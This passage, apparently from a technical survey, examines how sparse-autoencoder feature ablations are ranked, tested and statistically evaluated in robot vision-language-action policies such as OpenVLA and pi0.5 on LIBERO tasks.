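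All these figures assume independent rollouts. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Simulated trials can be correlated too. In one test of changed instructions, Grant and colleagues ran 500 rollouts per condition on π0.5. The software always used the same starting scene for each task, so the 500 rollouts covered only ten scenes. They give a precise success rate for those ten scenes but much weaker evidence about others.

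### What physical trials add to the cost

A simulator restores a scene instantly, but with a physical robot, someone has to put the objects back, watch the arm and judge the outcome. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) gives 10 or 50 as the number of trials researchers can typically run per policy, because trials take human effort and policies take time to compute their actions.

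Jin and colleagues' chip-approach test shows why testing features takes so long. In each rollout, the arm takes five seconds to move into position, runs for up to ten seconds (300 steps at 30 steps a second), and returns to its home pose. Between rollouts, someone has to rearrange the chips so that the policy can't succeed by repeating one movement. If each reset took a minute, 1,400 rollouts would take 29 hours. That would test one feature at one strength, and each SAE for this arm had 8,192 features. Someone must also supervise throughout, because a badly chosen edit can make the arm move violently.

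Physical tests are therefore small. Grant and colleagues measured the normal success rate of their physical arm with 210 rollouts, 30 on each of seven tasks, compared with hundreds of thousands in simulation. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 recent papers on VLAs and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 rollouts per condition. None gave confidence intervals or compared paired rollouts statistically. *Physical AI* calculates that even a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could have a true success rate as low as 83%.

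A team at the Toyota Research Institute uses a higher standard, described in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. For each task, policy and condition, the team runs 50 rollouts on hardware or 200 in simulation, in random order and without telling the evaluators which policy is running. It warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". Testing single features to the team's simulation standard would take 2,000 rollouts per feature in a LIBERO suite, 40 times as many as Jin and colleagues ran.

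### Finding events in the robot's movement

Jin and colleagues can test only a few features, so they look for those whose activity changes at important moments of a task, such as a grasp. They call this event-aligned ranking. They start with the gripper's path to identify these moments, so that the choice doesn't depend on the features themselves.

An existing method called Automatic Waypoint Extraction simplifies this path. It looks for the smallest set of points such that straight lines between them stay within a fixed distance of the real path at every step. Suppose the gripper travels sideways to a bowl, descends, rises, crosses to a plate and descends again. A single straight line from start to finish would miss the bowl, so the method adds points, the keyframes, where the path turns sharply. Rollouts have about four keyframes each in three of the LIBERO suites, and six or seven in LIBERO-10,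 where the tasks are longer.

The next step is to work out which keyframes from different rollouts show the same kind of event. The gripper's position isn't enough, because the robot may grasp an object and release it in nearly the same place, or pass through one spot in opposite directions. Jin and colleagues therefore describe each keyframe with three kinds of information:

- **Images:** the average of SigLIP's vectors for five camera frames around the keyframe
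- **Robot state:** the gripper's position and whether it has received a command to open or close
- **Progress:** how far through the rollout the keyframe comes

The researchers combine images, robot state and progress into one vector, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. A clustering algorithm starts with every keyframe in its own group and merges similar groups until the remaining ones are too far apart. The researchers keep only groups with keyframes from at least half of the task's rollouts. For OpenVLA, this left 173 of 230 groups across the four suites. Each remaining group counts as one event, such as "the gripper reaches the bowl".

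They chose the weights by hand so that the number of events in a task would be close to the number of keyframes in a typical rollout. They also had a vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write a short label for each OpenVLA event, but the ranking does not use these labels.

The method can find only events that change the gripper's path. If an object slips while the arm continues along the same line, there may be no keyframe at that moment. A feature that detects slipping could then score poorly, even though researchers would want to understand slipping.

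### Matching a feature to an event

Once Jin and colleagues have the events, they examine each feature's activation in a window of five steps on either side of every keyframe. They compare it with three shapes:

- **Pulse:** activity rises to a peak at the keyframe and falls again, as it might if the feature responds briefly to contact.
- **Step-up:** activity is low before the keyframe and high from then on, as it might be once the gripper has closed.
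- **Step-down:** activity is high before the keyframe and low from then on.

Each shape is a list of numbers, one per step. For an offset δ from the keyframe and a window of w steps on each side, the pulse has the value 1 − |δ|/(w + 1). The step-up has the value −1 before the keyframe and +1 from the keyframe onward, and the step-down has the opposite signs. The researchers subtract each shape's average from all its values and scale the result to length 1, which gives q̃. The score for a keyframe at time t is then

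s = max(0, Σ q̃(δ) · z(t + δ))

where z is the feature's activation and the sum runs from δ = −w to w. The values of q̃ add up to zero, so a feature that stays constant through the window scores zero, however active it is.

A shorter window, with two steps on each side, is easier to work through. The step-up values are (−1, −1, 1, 1, 1), with an average of 0.2. After the subtraction and scaling, they become about (−0.55, −0.55, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37). A feature whose activation goes from 0 to 3 at the keyframe scores 3 × (0.365 + 0.365 + 0.365) = 3.29. The same calculation for four possible features gives:

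| Activation over five steps | Pulse | Step-up | Step-down | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 | 1.08 | 3.29 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 24, 24, 24 | 1.43 | 4.38 | 0 | 22.4 |

The last row shows a weakness in the score. Its feature is always strongly active and changes by only a fifth, yet it scores higher than the feature that switches from off to on. Subtracting the average removes the constant part of the activity, but the score still grows with the absolute size of the change.

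To rank the features of a whole suite, Jin and colleagues combine the scores in four steps:

1. If one rollout has several keyframes for the same event, they average the scores for each shape separately.
2. They keep the shape with the highest average.
3. They average these values over all the rollouts that contain the event, so a rollout with many similar keyframes doesn't count more than the others.
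4. They average over all events in the suite:

S = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_M)/M

Here M is the number of events, and each c is the result for one event after step 3. The features with the highest S become the candidates.

The final average favors features that respond to many events. Across OpenVLA's 37 events in LIBERO-Goal, a feature that scores 20 at one event and 0 at the rest averages 0.54, while a feature that scores 1 at every event averages 1. The ranking would therefore place a general movement feature above one that responds strongly to turning on the stove. Researchers interested in a single task can avoid this by ranking features on that task's events alone, as Jin and colleagues do.

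### Other ways to choose candidates

Jin and colleagues compare event-aligned ranking with three simpler rankings. Window-mean ranking uses the same windows but ranks features by their average activation, without looking for a change. Task-mean ranking averages activation over every step of every rollout, so it needs no events. The random ranking picks from features that became active in at least one rollout, excluding any that the other rankings had selected.

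In the table above, window-mean ranking would put the constant feature second, and event-aligned ranking would put it last. The extra work of matching shapes is justified only if it finds more influential features than window-mean ranking does, and any ranking needs to do better than random selection to be useful.

The random ranking is an easy baseline to beat, though. A random feature may be active for only a few steps in one rollout, and removing it does nothing when it is inactive. High-scoring features are active more often or more strongly, so removing them usually changes the activation more, which could partly explain any larger effect on the robot.

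Grant and colleagues choose features by concept instead, such as an object or a type of motion. They compare the feature's activation in tasks that involve the concept with its activation in tasks that don't, using 100 to 200 rollouts per concept. The score is

score = d × f

where d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, and f is the share of samples in which the feature is among the 64 active ones. A feature with d = 3 that is active in 10% of samples scores 0.3, while one with d = 1.5 that is active in 80% scores 1.2. The second factor is there because editing a feature that is rarely active can rarely affect the robot.

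This approach connects features to named concepts more directly than event-aligned ranking does, but someone has to choose the concepts beforehand. The comparison can also match a feature to the wrong concept. If every task with a bowl also requires the arm to move left, a feature for moving left will score well for "bowl". Jin and colleagues avoid predefined concepts and score every active feature. Some other researchers first select features using activity statistics, then label them by watching videos.

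### Whether the rankings agree, and whether they are stable

Jin and colleagues measured how many top features each pair of rankings had in common:

| Site | Event-aligned and window-mean | Event-aligned and task-mean | Window-mean and task-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| π0.5 backbone | 52% | 52% | 100% |
| π0.5 action expert | 44% | 44% | 94% |

Window-mean and task-mean rankings select almost the same features, because features that are highly active around events tend to be highly active all the time. Similar results for the two rankings therefore add little evidence beyond either one alone. In OpenVLA, the event-aligned features, which change most at events, are nearly all different from the most active ones. In π0.5, about half of the event-aligned features are also among the most active, so comparing the two groups properly separates change from strength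 of activity only in OpenVLA.

A useful ranking should also change little when the researcher repeats the analysis. Jin and colleagues first kept the SAE fixed and changed the recorded rollouts. In one test on LIBERO-Spatial, they drew 1,000 new samples from the original rollouts, allowing repeats. In another, they redid both the clustering and the ranking 200 times, each time on a random 80% of the rollouts. The new rankings had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original, where 1 would mean the same order. Typically, all of OpenVLA's top five features stayed in the top five, but only two of the top three did so in π0.5's action expert.

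Retraining the SAE changes the selection much more. At most two of the top five features match between SAEs, even though the correlation between complete rankings is still about 0.9. The correlation can stay high because it covers all the active features. At OpenVLA's layer 31, roughly 3,000 features are active in LIBERO-Goal, so the top five could each fall a hundred places with almost no effect on the correlation. Researchers run rollouts only on the features at the very top of the list, where the ranking is least stable.

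Test results can be similar even when the selected features differ. Jin and colleagues selected the top three features from each of three SAEs for layer 17 of π0.5's action expert. They removed these features one at a time, in 100 combinations of task and starting scene that they hadn't used for ranking. The average drop in success ranged from 67 to 89 points across the three SAEs. Removing highly ranked features at this layer therefore lowered success with all three SAEs, but a claim about a particular feature, such as "feature 980 controls the approach", may apply only to the SAE that produced it.

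### Can cheaper signals replace rollouts?

Judging a feature from recordings would take much less computation than running full rollouts. A researcher could feed recorded images into the policy with and without the edit and compare the next action, which takes only two passes through the network. But as Jin and colleagues point out, a change in one action could be noise or could matter a great deal. The policy may correct a 3 mm error in its next few actions, or the error may make it miss the handle of a mug.

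Comparing actions with and without an edit can rule features out. If the simulator is repeatable and an edit changes none of OpenVLA's action tokens at any step of a recorded rollout, the edited robot would repeat that rollout exactly. At layer 31, this check takes little compute because only the final conversion into token scores has to run again. The check doesn't show which of the remaining features affect success.

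Another option is to use SAE features to measure how well the robot is doing. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a test of this idea with Octo, a policy that generates actions by diffusion, in the simulator SimplerEnv. Octo's features looked promising because their activity differed between tasks and between phases of a task, and was associated with success in a small pilot. The researchers built a reward from the features, generated several action chunks at a time and had the robot execute the one with the highest reward.

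This procedure found chunks with much higher rewards than randomly chosen ones, but the robot completed the task on only one of four seeds (random starting points for a rollout). It also succeeded on one of four when chunks were chosen at random or with a reward built from random features. The unmodified policy succeeded on all four, and the researchers' own sampling code, without the reward, succeeded on three.

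Four seeds are far too few to establish how much worse the method is. One success in four is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. If the two methods were equally good, a gap as large as four successes versus one would still arise by chance about 14% of the time. The result for random choice also suggests that the SAE reward may not have caused the failures, since switching between chunks could have disrupted the robot by itself. Still, the experiment is a concrete case where features associated with success, and a reward that was easy to increase, brought no visible improvement in the task.

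*CriticHack* (2026), a larger experiment, found a related problem with rewards that come from images. Robot policies learned to open a drawer while a separate model, such as Robometer, scored their behavior visually. Success increased, but so did the number of failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion instead, success rose at least as much and wrong-object failures didn't increase. Training optimizes a score much more strongly than ranking features once does, so the problem may be milder in feature selection. But a researcher who tests thousands of edits and keeps the one with the best visual score could still pick one that scored well because the scoring model was wrong.

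Getting more information from each rollout is a safer way to run fewer of them. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* describes a test that lets researchers check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough, without raising the false alarm rate. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this approach to partial credit for progress and continuous measures such as smoothness, and reports savings of up to 70% compared with tests that fix the number of rollouts in advance.

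Arkhangelskiy instead compares the full distribution of times that policies take to complete an operation. With 30 or fewer rollouts per object, this comparison revealed two differences between policies that success rates alone did not, but it could not distinguish the two most similar policies. The same measure could detect a feature edit that makes a robot take twice as long to put the bowl on the plate without changing its success rate.

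## How the place of the edit changes the result

Jin and colleagues removed their candidate features one at a time, for whole rollouts and with residual write-back, at nine places in two policies. They tested five features per ranking in OpenVLA and three at each layer of π0.5. The table gives the average change in success across the four LIBERO suites, in percentage points:

| Place of the edit | Unedited success | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random |
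|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 0 | 96.8% | −2.2 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 5 | 96.8% | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | −2.7 | −2.2 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 16 | 96.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | −96.4 | −96.4 | −96.4 | −0.7 |
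| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | −95.6 | −96.2 | −96.2 | −23.4 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | −96.4 | −96.2 | −96.4 | −8.1 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | −81.2 | −96.4 | −96.4 | −7.1 |

In OpenVLA, removing an event-aligned feature reduced success more than four times as much as removing one of the most active features, and removing random features did not reduce it. A feature's change in activity around events was therefore a better guide to its influence than its average activity. Three of the five event-aligned features accounted for nearly all of the drop, or roughly 30 points each. In one example, the unedited robot picked up the cream cheese and put it in a basket, but with feature 19249 removed, the robot failed to locate, grasp or place the cheese.

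In π0.5's backbone, none of the top-ranked features mattered much, whichever ranking was used. The largest drop in success was 2.8 points. Each figure has a standard error of about one point if the rollouts are independent, so that drop could be a small real effect or the largest chance difference among 16 comparisons. Jin and colleagues also checked whether they had picked uninformative features. The backbone has positions for a camera that LIBERO doesn't provide and for padding after short instructions, and a feature could rank highly because of its activity there. When they recomputed the rankings without those positions and removed the new top features, success stayed between 94.5% and 96.3%.

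In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from completing tasks. Event-aligned ranking had no advantage, and at layer 17 removing the features it found was slightly less damaging than removing the most active ones. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity and see no sign that the features matter only for particular events. So many success rates are at or near 0% that the table can't show which of these features matter most.

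The random features in the expert had uneven effects, which their averages don't show. At layer 17, the three random picks changed success by −23.4, +1.6 and +0.6 points. Each number is an average over four features, one per suite, because each suite has its own SAE. If editing one of the four made the robot fail every time and editing the other three had no effect, the average would be about −24. It therefore seems that one of the 12 random features at layer 17 was essential and the other 11 were not. Layer 11 shows the same pattern. At layer 5, all three picks lowered success by between 21 and 25 points, which would fit three essential features out of 12.

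### What an edit can still reach

Jin and colleagues attribute the contrast within π0.5 to the route from the edited activation to the robot's motion. The route is direct in the action expert, which computes the direction v from the stream that the hook edits. Suppose the edit shifts one number in v by 0.3 at every update. Each update adds 0.1 · v, so without correction the corresponding joint angle is off by 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3 after ten updates. The network receives the shifted angle at the next update and may correct some of the error, but the hook disturbs that calculation too.

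An edit in the backbone takes a longer route, through the stored keys and values. *VLAFlow* (2026) gives the calculation explicitly for a policy with a similar design. At layer i, the expert joins the backbone's keys and values to its own:

K̃ᵢ = [Kᵢ(backbone); Kᵢ(expert)] and Ṽᵢ = [Vᵢ(backbone); Vᵢ(expert)]

It then compares its queries Qᵢ with all the keys and takes a weighted sum of the values:

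softmax(QᵢK̃ᵢᵀ/√d) · Ṽᵢ

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. The full formula also includes a mask that blocks some connections. Suppose an action token gives 60% of its weight to backbone tokens and 40% to action tokens. If an edit adds the same small vector to every backbone value and leaves the keys unchanged, the result changes by 60% of that vector. The expert adds this result to a stream that also contains the outputs of its earlier layers.

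The depth of the edit also limits which expert layers it can affect. Editing a backbone layer's output can change the keys and values of only the layers that follow. An edit after layer 0 can therefore change the keys and values used by 17 of the expert's 18 layers, while an edit after layer 16 can change those used by only one.

After an edit at layer 31, OpenVLA's only remaining step is to convert the result into token scores, so removing a feature there changes an action token only if a different bin then has the highest score.

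### Removing sixteen backbone features at once

Limited reach can't fully explain why removing single features from the backbone did so little. At layer 0, an edit can influence almost the entire action expert, yet even the top event-aligned features cost only 2.2 points. Jin and colleagues therefore removed 16 random active features together and repeated the test with three random selections. The table shows the average change in success for each suite, again in percentage points:

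| Backbone layer | Expert layers an edit can reach | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 of 18 | −31.3 | −45.5 | −89.8 | −15.5 |
| 5 | 12 of 18 | −11.3 | −10.1 | −18.5 | −8.8 |
| 11 | 6 of 18 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −1.1 | −12.8 |
| 16 | 1 of 18 | +2.2 | +1.2 | −0.8 | +1.5 |

Removing the features at layer 0 reduced success on LIBERO-Goal to 8%, while removing them at layer 16 left it at 96%. The backbone therefore influences whether π0.5 succeeds, even though removing a single feature there rarely has a visible effect on success.

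Averaged over the four suites, removing 16 features at layer 0 lowered performance by about 46 points. Removing a single random feature there lowered it by 0.7 points, give or take about one. If the effects added up, removing 16 features would lower it by about 11 points. Other features may be able to make up for one missing feature but not for 16. Or the policy may tolerate a small disturbance in the backbone but fail once the disturbance passes some limit. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

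The decline with depth fits the explanation based on stored keys and values, with one exception. On LIBERO-10, removing features at layer 11 hurt performance more than removing them at layer 5. Results varied widely across the three selections at layer 11, with a standard deviation of 7 points, so the exception may come from the particular features drawn. But depth changes more than the edit's reach. An early edit passes through more backbone layers that could amplify it, and 16 features may make up a larger part of the activation at one layer than at another.

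Which expert layers an edit can reach may also matter more than how many. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, to trace how images and instructions influence the actions of three policies, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. In all three, the relevant information influenced the action expert through a narrow band of middle-to-late layers. Keeping only 3 of MolmoBot's 36 connections between backbone and expert reduced computation by up to a third, with comparable success over 3,000 rollouts. If most of the information in π0.5 passes through such a band, an edit at layer 0 can disturb all of it, while an edit at layer 16 may come too late to affect most of it.

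The large differences between suites suggest that removing the 16 features mostly destroys information about the instruction. LIBERO-Goal uses the same scene for all ten tasks, so only the instruction identifies the task. When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction, success was lowest on LIBERO-Goal (5.8%), followed by LIBERO-Object (31.6%), LIBERO-Spatial (55.0%) and LIBERO-10 (56.6%). After the removal at layer 0, the suites come in the same order, at 8%, 53%, 67% and 77%, though the order of four suites would match by chance one time in 24. Grant and colleagues also found that the backbone takes information from the instruction in its early layers. They could replace a missing instruction with an edit at layer 2 or layer 5, but a pilot test at layers 9 and 13 failed.

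### Two hooks in the same OpenVLA layer

The place of an edit can matter even within one layer. Besides comparing reconstructions of layer 31's MLP output and of its full residual stream on LIBERO-Spatial, Jin and colleagues removed the top five event-aligned features of each SAE, one at a time:

| Hook | Success with the SAE's reconstruction | Success with one feature removed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 83% | 75.2% |
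| Residual stream | 67% | 51.6% |

Only the first number was measured with replacement write-back, so subtracting the second from it doesn't give the effect of the removal. Both removals start from the unmodified policy, so the values in the last column can be compared directly. Success was 23.6 points lower after removing a feature from the residual stream than after removing one from the MLP output.

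Reach can't explain this gap. The layer produces its final output by adding the MLP's output to the stream:

final stream = stream before the MLP + MLP output

If a hook subtracts the vector (0.6, 0.8) from the MLP's output, the final stream changes by exactly (−0.6, −0.8). Subtracting the same vector from the stream itself has the same effect, so everything the policy computes afterwards is the same too. The difference in results between the two edit locations must therefore arise because the researcher subtracts different vectors depending on which SAE is used. An SAE trained on the full stream can find a feature that earlier layers built up, and removing that feature may change the activation more.

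The size of the gap is uncertain because success varied much more among the five residual-stream features, with a standard deviation of 27 points, than among the MLP features, with 6 points. A different set of five residual-stream features could have produced a noticeably smaller gap.

### Single-feature removal in other policies

Grant and colleagues removed single concept-related features from five policies and tested each one on individual tasks. For each layer, they then counted the combinations of feature and task in which success fell by at least 50 percentage points:

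| Policy | Combinations with no change in success | Combinations with a drop of 50 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 54% | 40% or more at most layers of the action expert |
| GR00T N1.5 | 59% | 40% or more at most layers of the action transformer |
| X-VLA | 82% | under 10% at almost every layer |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92% | under 10% at almost every layer |
| SmolVLA | 28% | under 10% at almost every layer of the action expert |

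In π0.5, removing a feature usually either did nothing or caused a severe drop. The width of the activations doesn't explain the difference between policies. Activations in π0.5's action expert and in X-VLA are both 1,024 values wide, yet severe drops were common in π0.5 and rare in X-VLA.

A policy can also depend heavily on a layer yet tolerate the loss of a single feature in it. X-VLA completed no tasks when Grant and colleagues set the output of any one of its 24 layers to zero, but it usually worked normally when they removed one feature. Several features may provide the same information, or the selection method may have missed the features that matter.

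SmolVLA's low rate of severe drops is harder to interpret. Its hook edits only the MLP's output, and the comparison in OpenVLA suggests that such edits can have weaker effects. SmolVLA also succeeds in only 41% of unedited rollouts on LIBERO-10, so on a typical task in that suite even a fall to zero would not reach the 50-point threshold for a severe drop. On LIBERO-Spatial, removing features from its action expert lowered success by an average of 18 points.

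GR00T N1.5 is a useful check on the explanation based on stored keys and values because its parts connect differently. Its vision-language model passes the output of one layer through four further layers, and the action transformer reads only the final result. An edit at any earlier point can therefore affect every action transformer layer that reads this result. Yet when Grant and colleagues removed features during the early part of each rollout, success fell by about 15 points for features in the vision-language model and about 50 for features in the action transformer. The limited reach of edits may explain why π0.5's late backbone layers are less sensitive, but something else must explain the lower sensitivity of GR00T's vision-language model.

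The choice of features also changes how sensitive a site appears. In one test on π0.5 and LIBERO-Object, removing features that Grant and colleagues had selected for a concept left success at 93%, while removing features selected because their activity followed the robot's actions lowered success by 14 points. Both effects are much smaller than the near-total collapse that Jin and colleagues saw with their top-ranked features.

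### Can the sites be compared directly?

A larger drop at one site may mean that the policy depends more on the features there, or that the researcher disturbed the activation more. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues matched the size of different edits at the same site, but they did not match sizes between sites, so the reasoning below relies on other numbers from their study.

The SAEs divide the activations into very different numbers of features. On average, 64 features are active at once everywhere, but the pool from which they come varies:

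| Site | Features that ever become active | Share of them active at a typical moment | Change after removing a random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | about 2,600 | 2% | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 5 | about 2,050 | 3% | −0.5 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | about 420 | 15% | −0.7 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | about 150 | 42% | −23.4 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | about 870 | 7% | −8.1 |
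| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | about 990 | 6% | −7.1 |

At layer 5 of the expert, an average feature is active 42% of the time, so removing it alters a large part of the rollout. In OpenVLA, an average feature is active only 2% of the time, and removing it usually changes nothing. This could partly explain why removing random features did the most damage at layer 5. It can't be the only reason, because removing random features did less harm at layer 0 than at layers 11 and 17, even though those at layer 0 are active more often.

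The size of each edit matters too, since removing a feature subtracts its whole contribution. If an activation of length 100 were the sum of 64 equally long contributions at right angles to each other, each would have length 100/√64 = 12.5, and removing one would be a modest change. If one contribution instead had length 90 in an activation of the same total length, removing it would leave √(100² − 90²), or about 44. A site with a few dominant features would therefore look very sensitive in this experiment, even if the policy tolerated small edits there.

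The size of the edits alone is unlikely to explain the OpenVLA results. The window-mean and task-mean rankings select the features with the highest average activation, so removing those features should usually be the larger edit. Yet removing them causes a drop of only four or five points, compared with 19 for the event-aligned features. An event-aligned feature could still have a brief, very large peak during a grasp, which an average over the rollout would hide.

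The two policies also respond in opposite ways to SAE reconstruction and to the removal of a single feature. Replacing the activation at layer 31 with the SAE's reconstruction cut OpenVLA's success by about half, while removing a single feature reduced it much less. At layer 17 of π0.5's action expert, the reconstruction did no harm, although its typical error was about 20% of the activation's distance from its average, but removing one top feature was usually disastrous. So either these features make up much more than a fifth of the activation's variation, or a change along their directions does more damage than an equally large error spread over many directions.

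The table of drops exaggerates the gap between OpenVLA and the action expert in two ways. OpenVLA's success rate without edits is only 68%, so it can't fall as far. Its average also covers five features, of which only three had much effect, while π0.5's covers three. If Jin and colleagues had tested only three in OpenVLA as well, the average drop would have been around 30 points, or more than 40% of the unedited success rate. That's still far less than in the action expert. OpenVLA's earlier layers, which the removal test left out, might also be more sensitive than layer 31.

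Grant and colleagues' results make it less likely that small SAEs alone explain the action expert's sensitivity. With their larger SAEs, severe drops in success were still common in π0.5's action expert but rare in OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA, where they used the same type of SAE with the same limit on active features. To measure how much of the remaining difference comes from the site itself, researchers would have to change each activation by the same fraction of its length, then compare the drops in success.

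## What a drop in task success does and does not prove

When Jin and colleagues removed event-aligned features from OpenVLA, success fell by 19 points on average. Suppose one of these features becomes active whenever the gripper closes on a bowl. It's tempting to call it the "grasp the bowl" feature and to conclude that the policy uses it to grasp bowls. But that conclusion combines four claims, and each needs its own test:

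| Claim | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changed the robot's behavior | Compare edited and unedited rollouts from the same starting scenes | A difference too large to be chance |
| This direction matters more than others | Make edits of equal size along other directions at the same site | A smaller effect along the other directions |
| The feature serves one task or event | Remove the feature in other tasks or at other moments | Little or no effect there |
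| The feature alone can produce the behavior | Switch the feature on when the robot would otherwise do something else | The robot performs the behavior |

A feature that helps keep the arm steady, for example, would pass the first test and fail the third. Removing it would make the robot drop bowls, but also milk cartons and cans of soup.

### Did the edit change the behavior?

There is strong evidence that removing features from π0.5's action expert changes the robot's behavior. When Jin and colleagues repeated the layer 17 test on LIBERO-Goal with new starting scenes and separately trained SAEs, success fell by an average of 67.0 to 88.7 points, compared with 69.4 in the original test. With the original SAE, the two of three features that had stopped the robot completely in the first test did so again, with no successes in 100 rollouts each.

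The original average drop of 69.4 points therefore combines very different effects from three features. If two of them each reduced success from about 97% to zero, the third must have reduced it by only about 14 points.

These drops are too large to be due to chance, but the tests compare removing a feature with making no edit. The results would look the same if π0.5 failed after any edit of that size, whatever its direction.

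### Why random features are a weak comparison

Jin and colleagues included random features in their main experiments to deal with this problem. But many random features are rarely active, so removing one is often a much smaller edit.

A rollout of 100 OpenVLA actions contains 700 activations. Suppose an event-aligned feature is active in 80% of them with an average score of 10, and a random feature is active in 2% with an average score of 3. If both directions have length 1, removing the first feature subtracts a total length of 0.8 × 700 × 10 = 5,600 over the rollout, while removing the second subtracts 0.02 × 700 × 3 = 42. The second edit is so much smaller that comparing the two couldn't show that the first direction is special.

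### Comparing edits of equal size

Jin and colleagues ran a further test to separate the effect of an edit's direction from the effect of its size. They tested layer 31 of OpenVLA and layer 17 of π0.5's action expert on 20 tasks, five from each LIBERO suite, with ten starting scenes per task. For each task, they picked the SAE feature with the highest event-aligned score and scaled it by α = 0.6, which removes 40% of its contribution.

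They then made edits of the same length along directions that don't come from an SAE. At every step, the hook works out how far the SAE edit would move the current activation:

δ = 0.4 · zᵢ · ‖dᵢ‖

where zᵢ is the feature's score and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its direction. Instead of making that edit, the hook subtracts the same length along another direction v, whose own length is 1:

h' = h − δv

If the feature has a score of 5 and a direction of length 1, both edits move the activation by 2. If the feature is inactive, neither edit changes the activation. The two edits therefore match in timing as well as size, at least until the robots' paths diverge and the feature's scores differ between rollouts.

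The researchers tried five kinds of direction:

- **Single neuron:** one of the numbers that make up the activation
- **PCA:** one of the 64 directions along which recorded activations vary most (principal component analysis)
- **ICA:** one of 64 directions whose strengths are as statistically independent as possible (independent component analysis)
- **Random:** one of 64 random directions at right angles to each other
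- **Difference in means:** the average activation around events minus the average at other times

For the first four, they chose the candidate with the highest event-aligned score, just as they did for the SAE. The "random" direction is therefore the best of 64, which makes it a stricter control than a single random draw. These are the success rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Edit | π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | OpenVLA, layer 31 |
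|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% (97.5 to 100.0) | 72.0% (66.5 to 77.5) |
| SAE feature | 77.0% (74.0 to 80.0) | 72.5% (67.0 to 78.0) |
| PCA | 79.5% (78.5 to 80.0) | 73.0% (67.5 to 78.5) |
| Single neuron | 83.0% (81.0 to 84.5) | 71.0% (65.5 to 76.5) |
| ICA | 84.0% (82.5 to 85.0) | 73.0% (67.5 to 78.5) |
| Random | 89.0% (86.0 to 91.5) | 70.5% (65.0 to 76.0) |
| Difference in means | 90.5% (87.5 to 93.0) | 72.5% (67.0 to 78.0) |

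In π0.5, editing the SAE feature lowered success by 22 points, and editing a random direction lowered it by 10. So almost half of the SAE feature's effect could come from disturbing the activation by a similar amount in any direction. The remaining 12 points suggest that the feature's direction matters more than a random one.

The test doesn't show that the SAE found a better direction than PCA, a simpler method. Their effects differ by 2.5 percentage points, or 5 rollouts out of 200, and the interval for PCA lies entirely within the one for the SAE. This overlap doesn't prove that the effects are equal, and an interval for the paired difference would be a more sensitive comparison. But the SAE feature also had an advantage, because the researchers chose it from the SAE's full set of features and chose the PCA direction from only 64 candidates.

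Even the intervals that don't overlap should be read with care, because they are surprisingly narrow. For 159 successes in 200 independent rollouts, the usual interval would run from about 74% to 85%, but the one for PCA runs from 78.5% to 80.0%. An interval this narrow can arise if the calculation resamples rollouts only within each task, as the researchers did in another test, and the policy always succeeds or always fails on most tasks. For instance, 15 tasks with ten successes in ten rollouts, one with nine and four with none would give exactly the reported result and interval.

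If that is what happened, the intervals describe how the result would vary with new starting scenes for the same 20 tasks. We can infer little from them about other tasks. The SAE feature's advantage over the random direction is 24 rollouts, which could come from two or three tasks.

In OpenVLA, no edit at α = 0.6 had a clear effect, so we can't rank the directions from this test. The edits were probably too weak to change the chosen action bin often enough to matter. The 19-point drop came from removing features completely, and that removal still hasn't been compared with another edit of equal size. The best available evidence that direction matters in OpenVLA is that removing the most active features, probably a larger edit, reduced task success less.

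### Better controls for size and content

One improvement would be to use more random directions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a study of language models, compares SAE features with five random directions at several strengths, and with 50 at one strength. With 50, a researcher can see how much the effects of random directions vary. If a feature were no different from a random direction, it would have a larger effect than all 50 only about 1 time in 51.

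Running more rollouts would help too. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a policy with an added internal signal, using the same 2,402 rollouts for every condition:

| Content of the signal | Successes out of 2,402 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,255 | – |
| Taken from another rollout | 2,218 | 1.5 |
| Random, same size | 2,167 | 3.7 |

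Assuming independent rollouts, the 3.7-point drop has a standard error of about 0.8 points with 2,402 rollouts per condition. The standard error would have been about 2.7 points with only 200 per condition.

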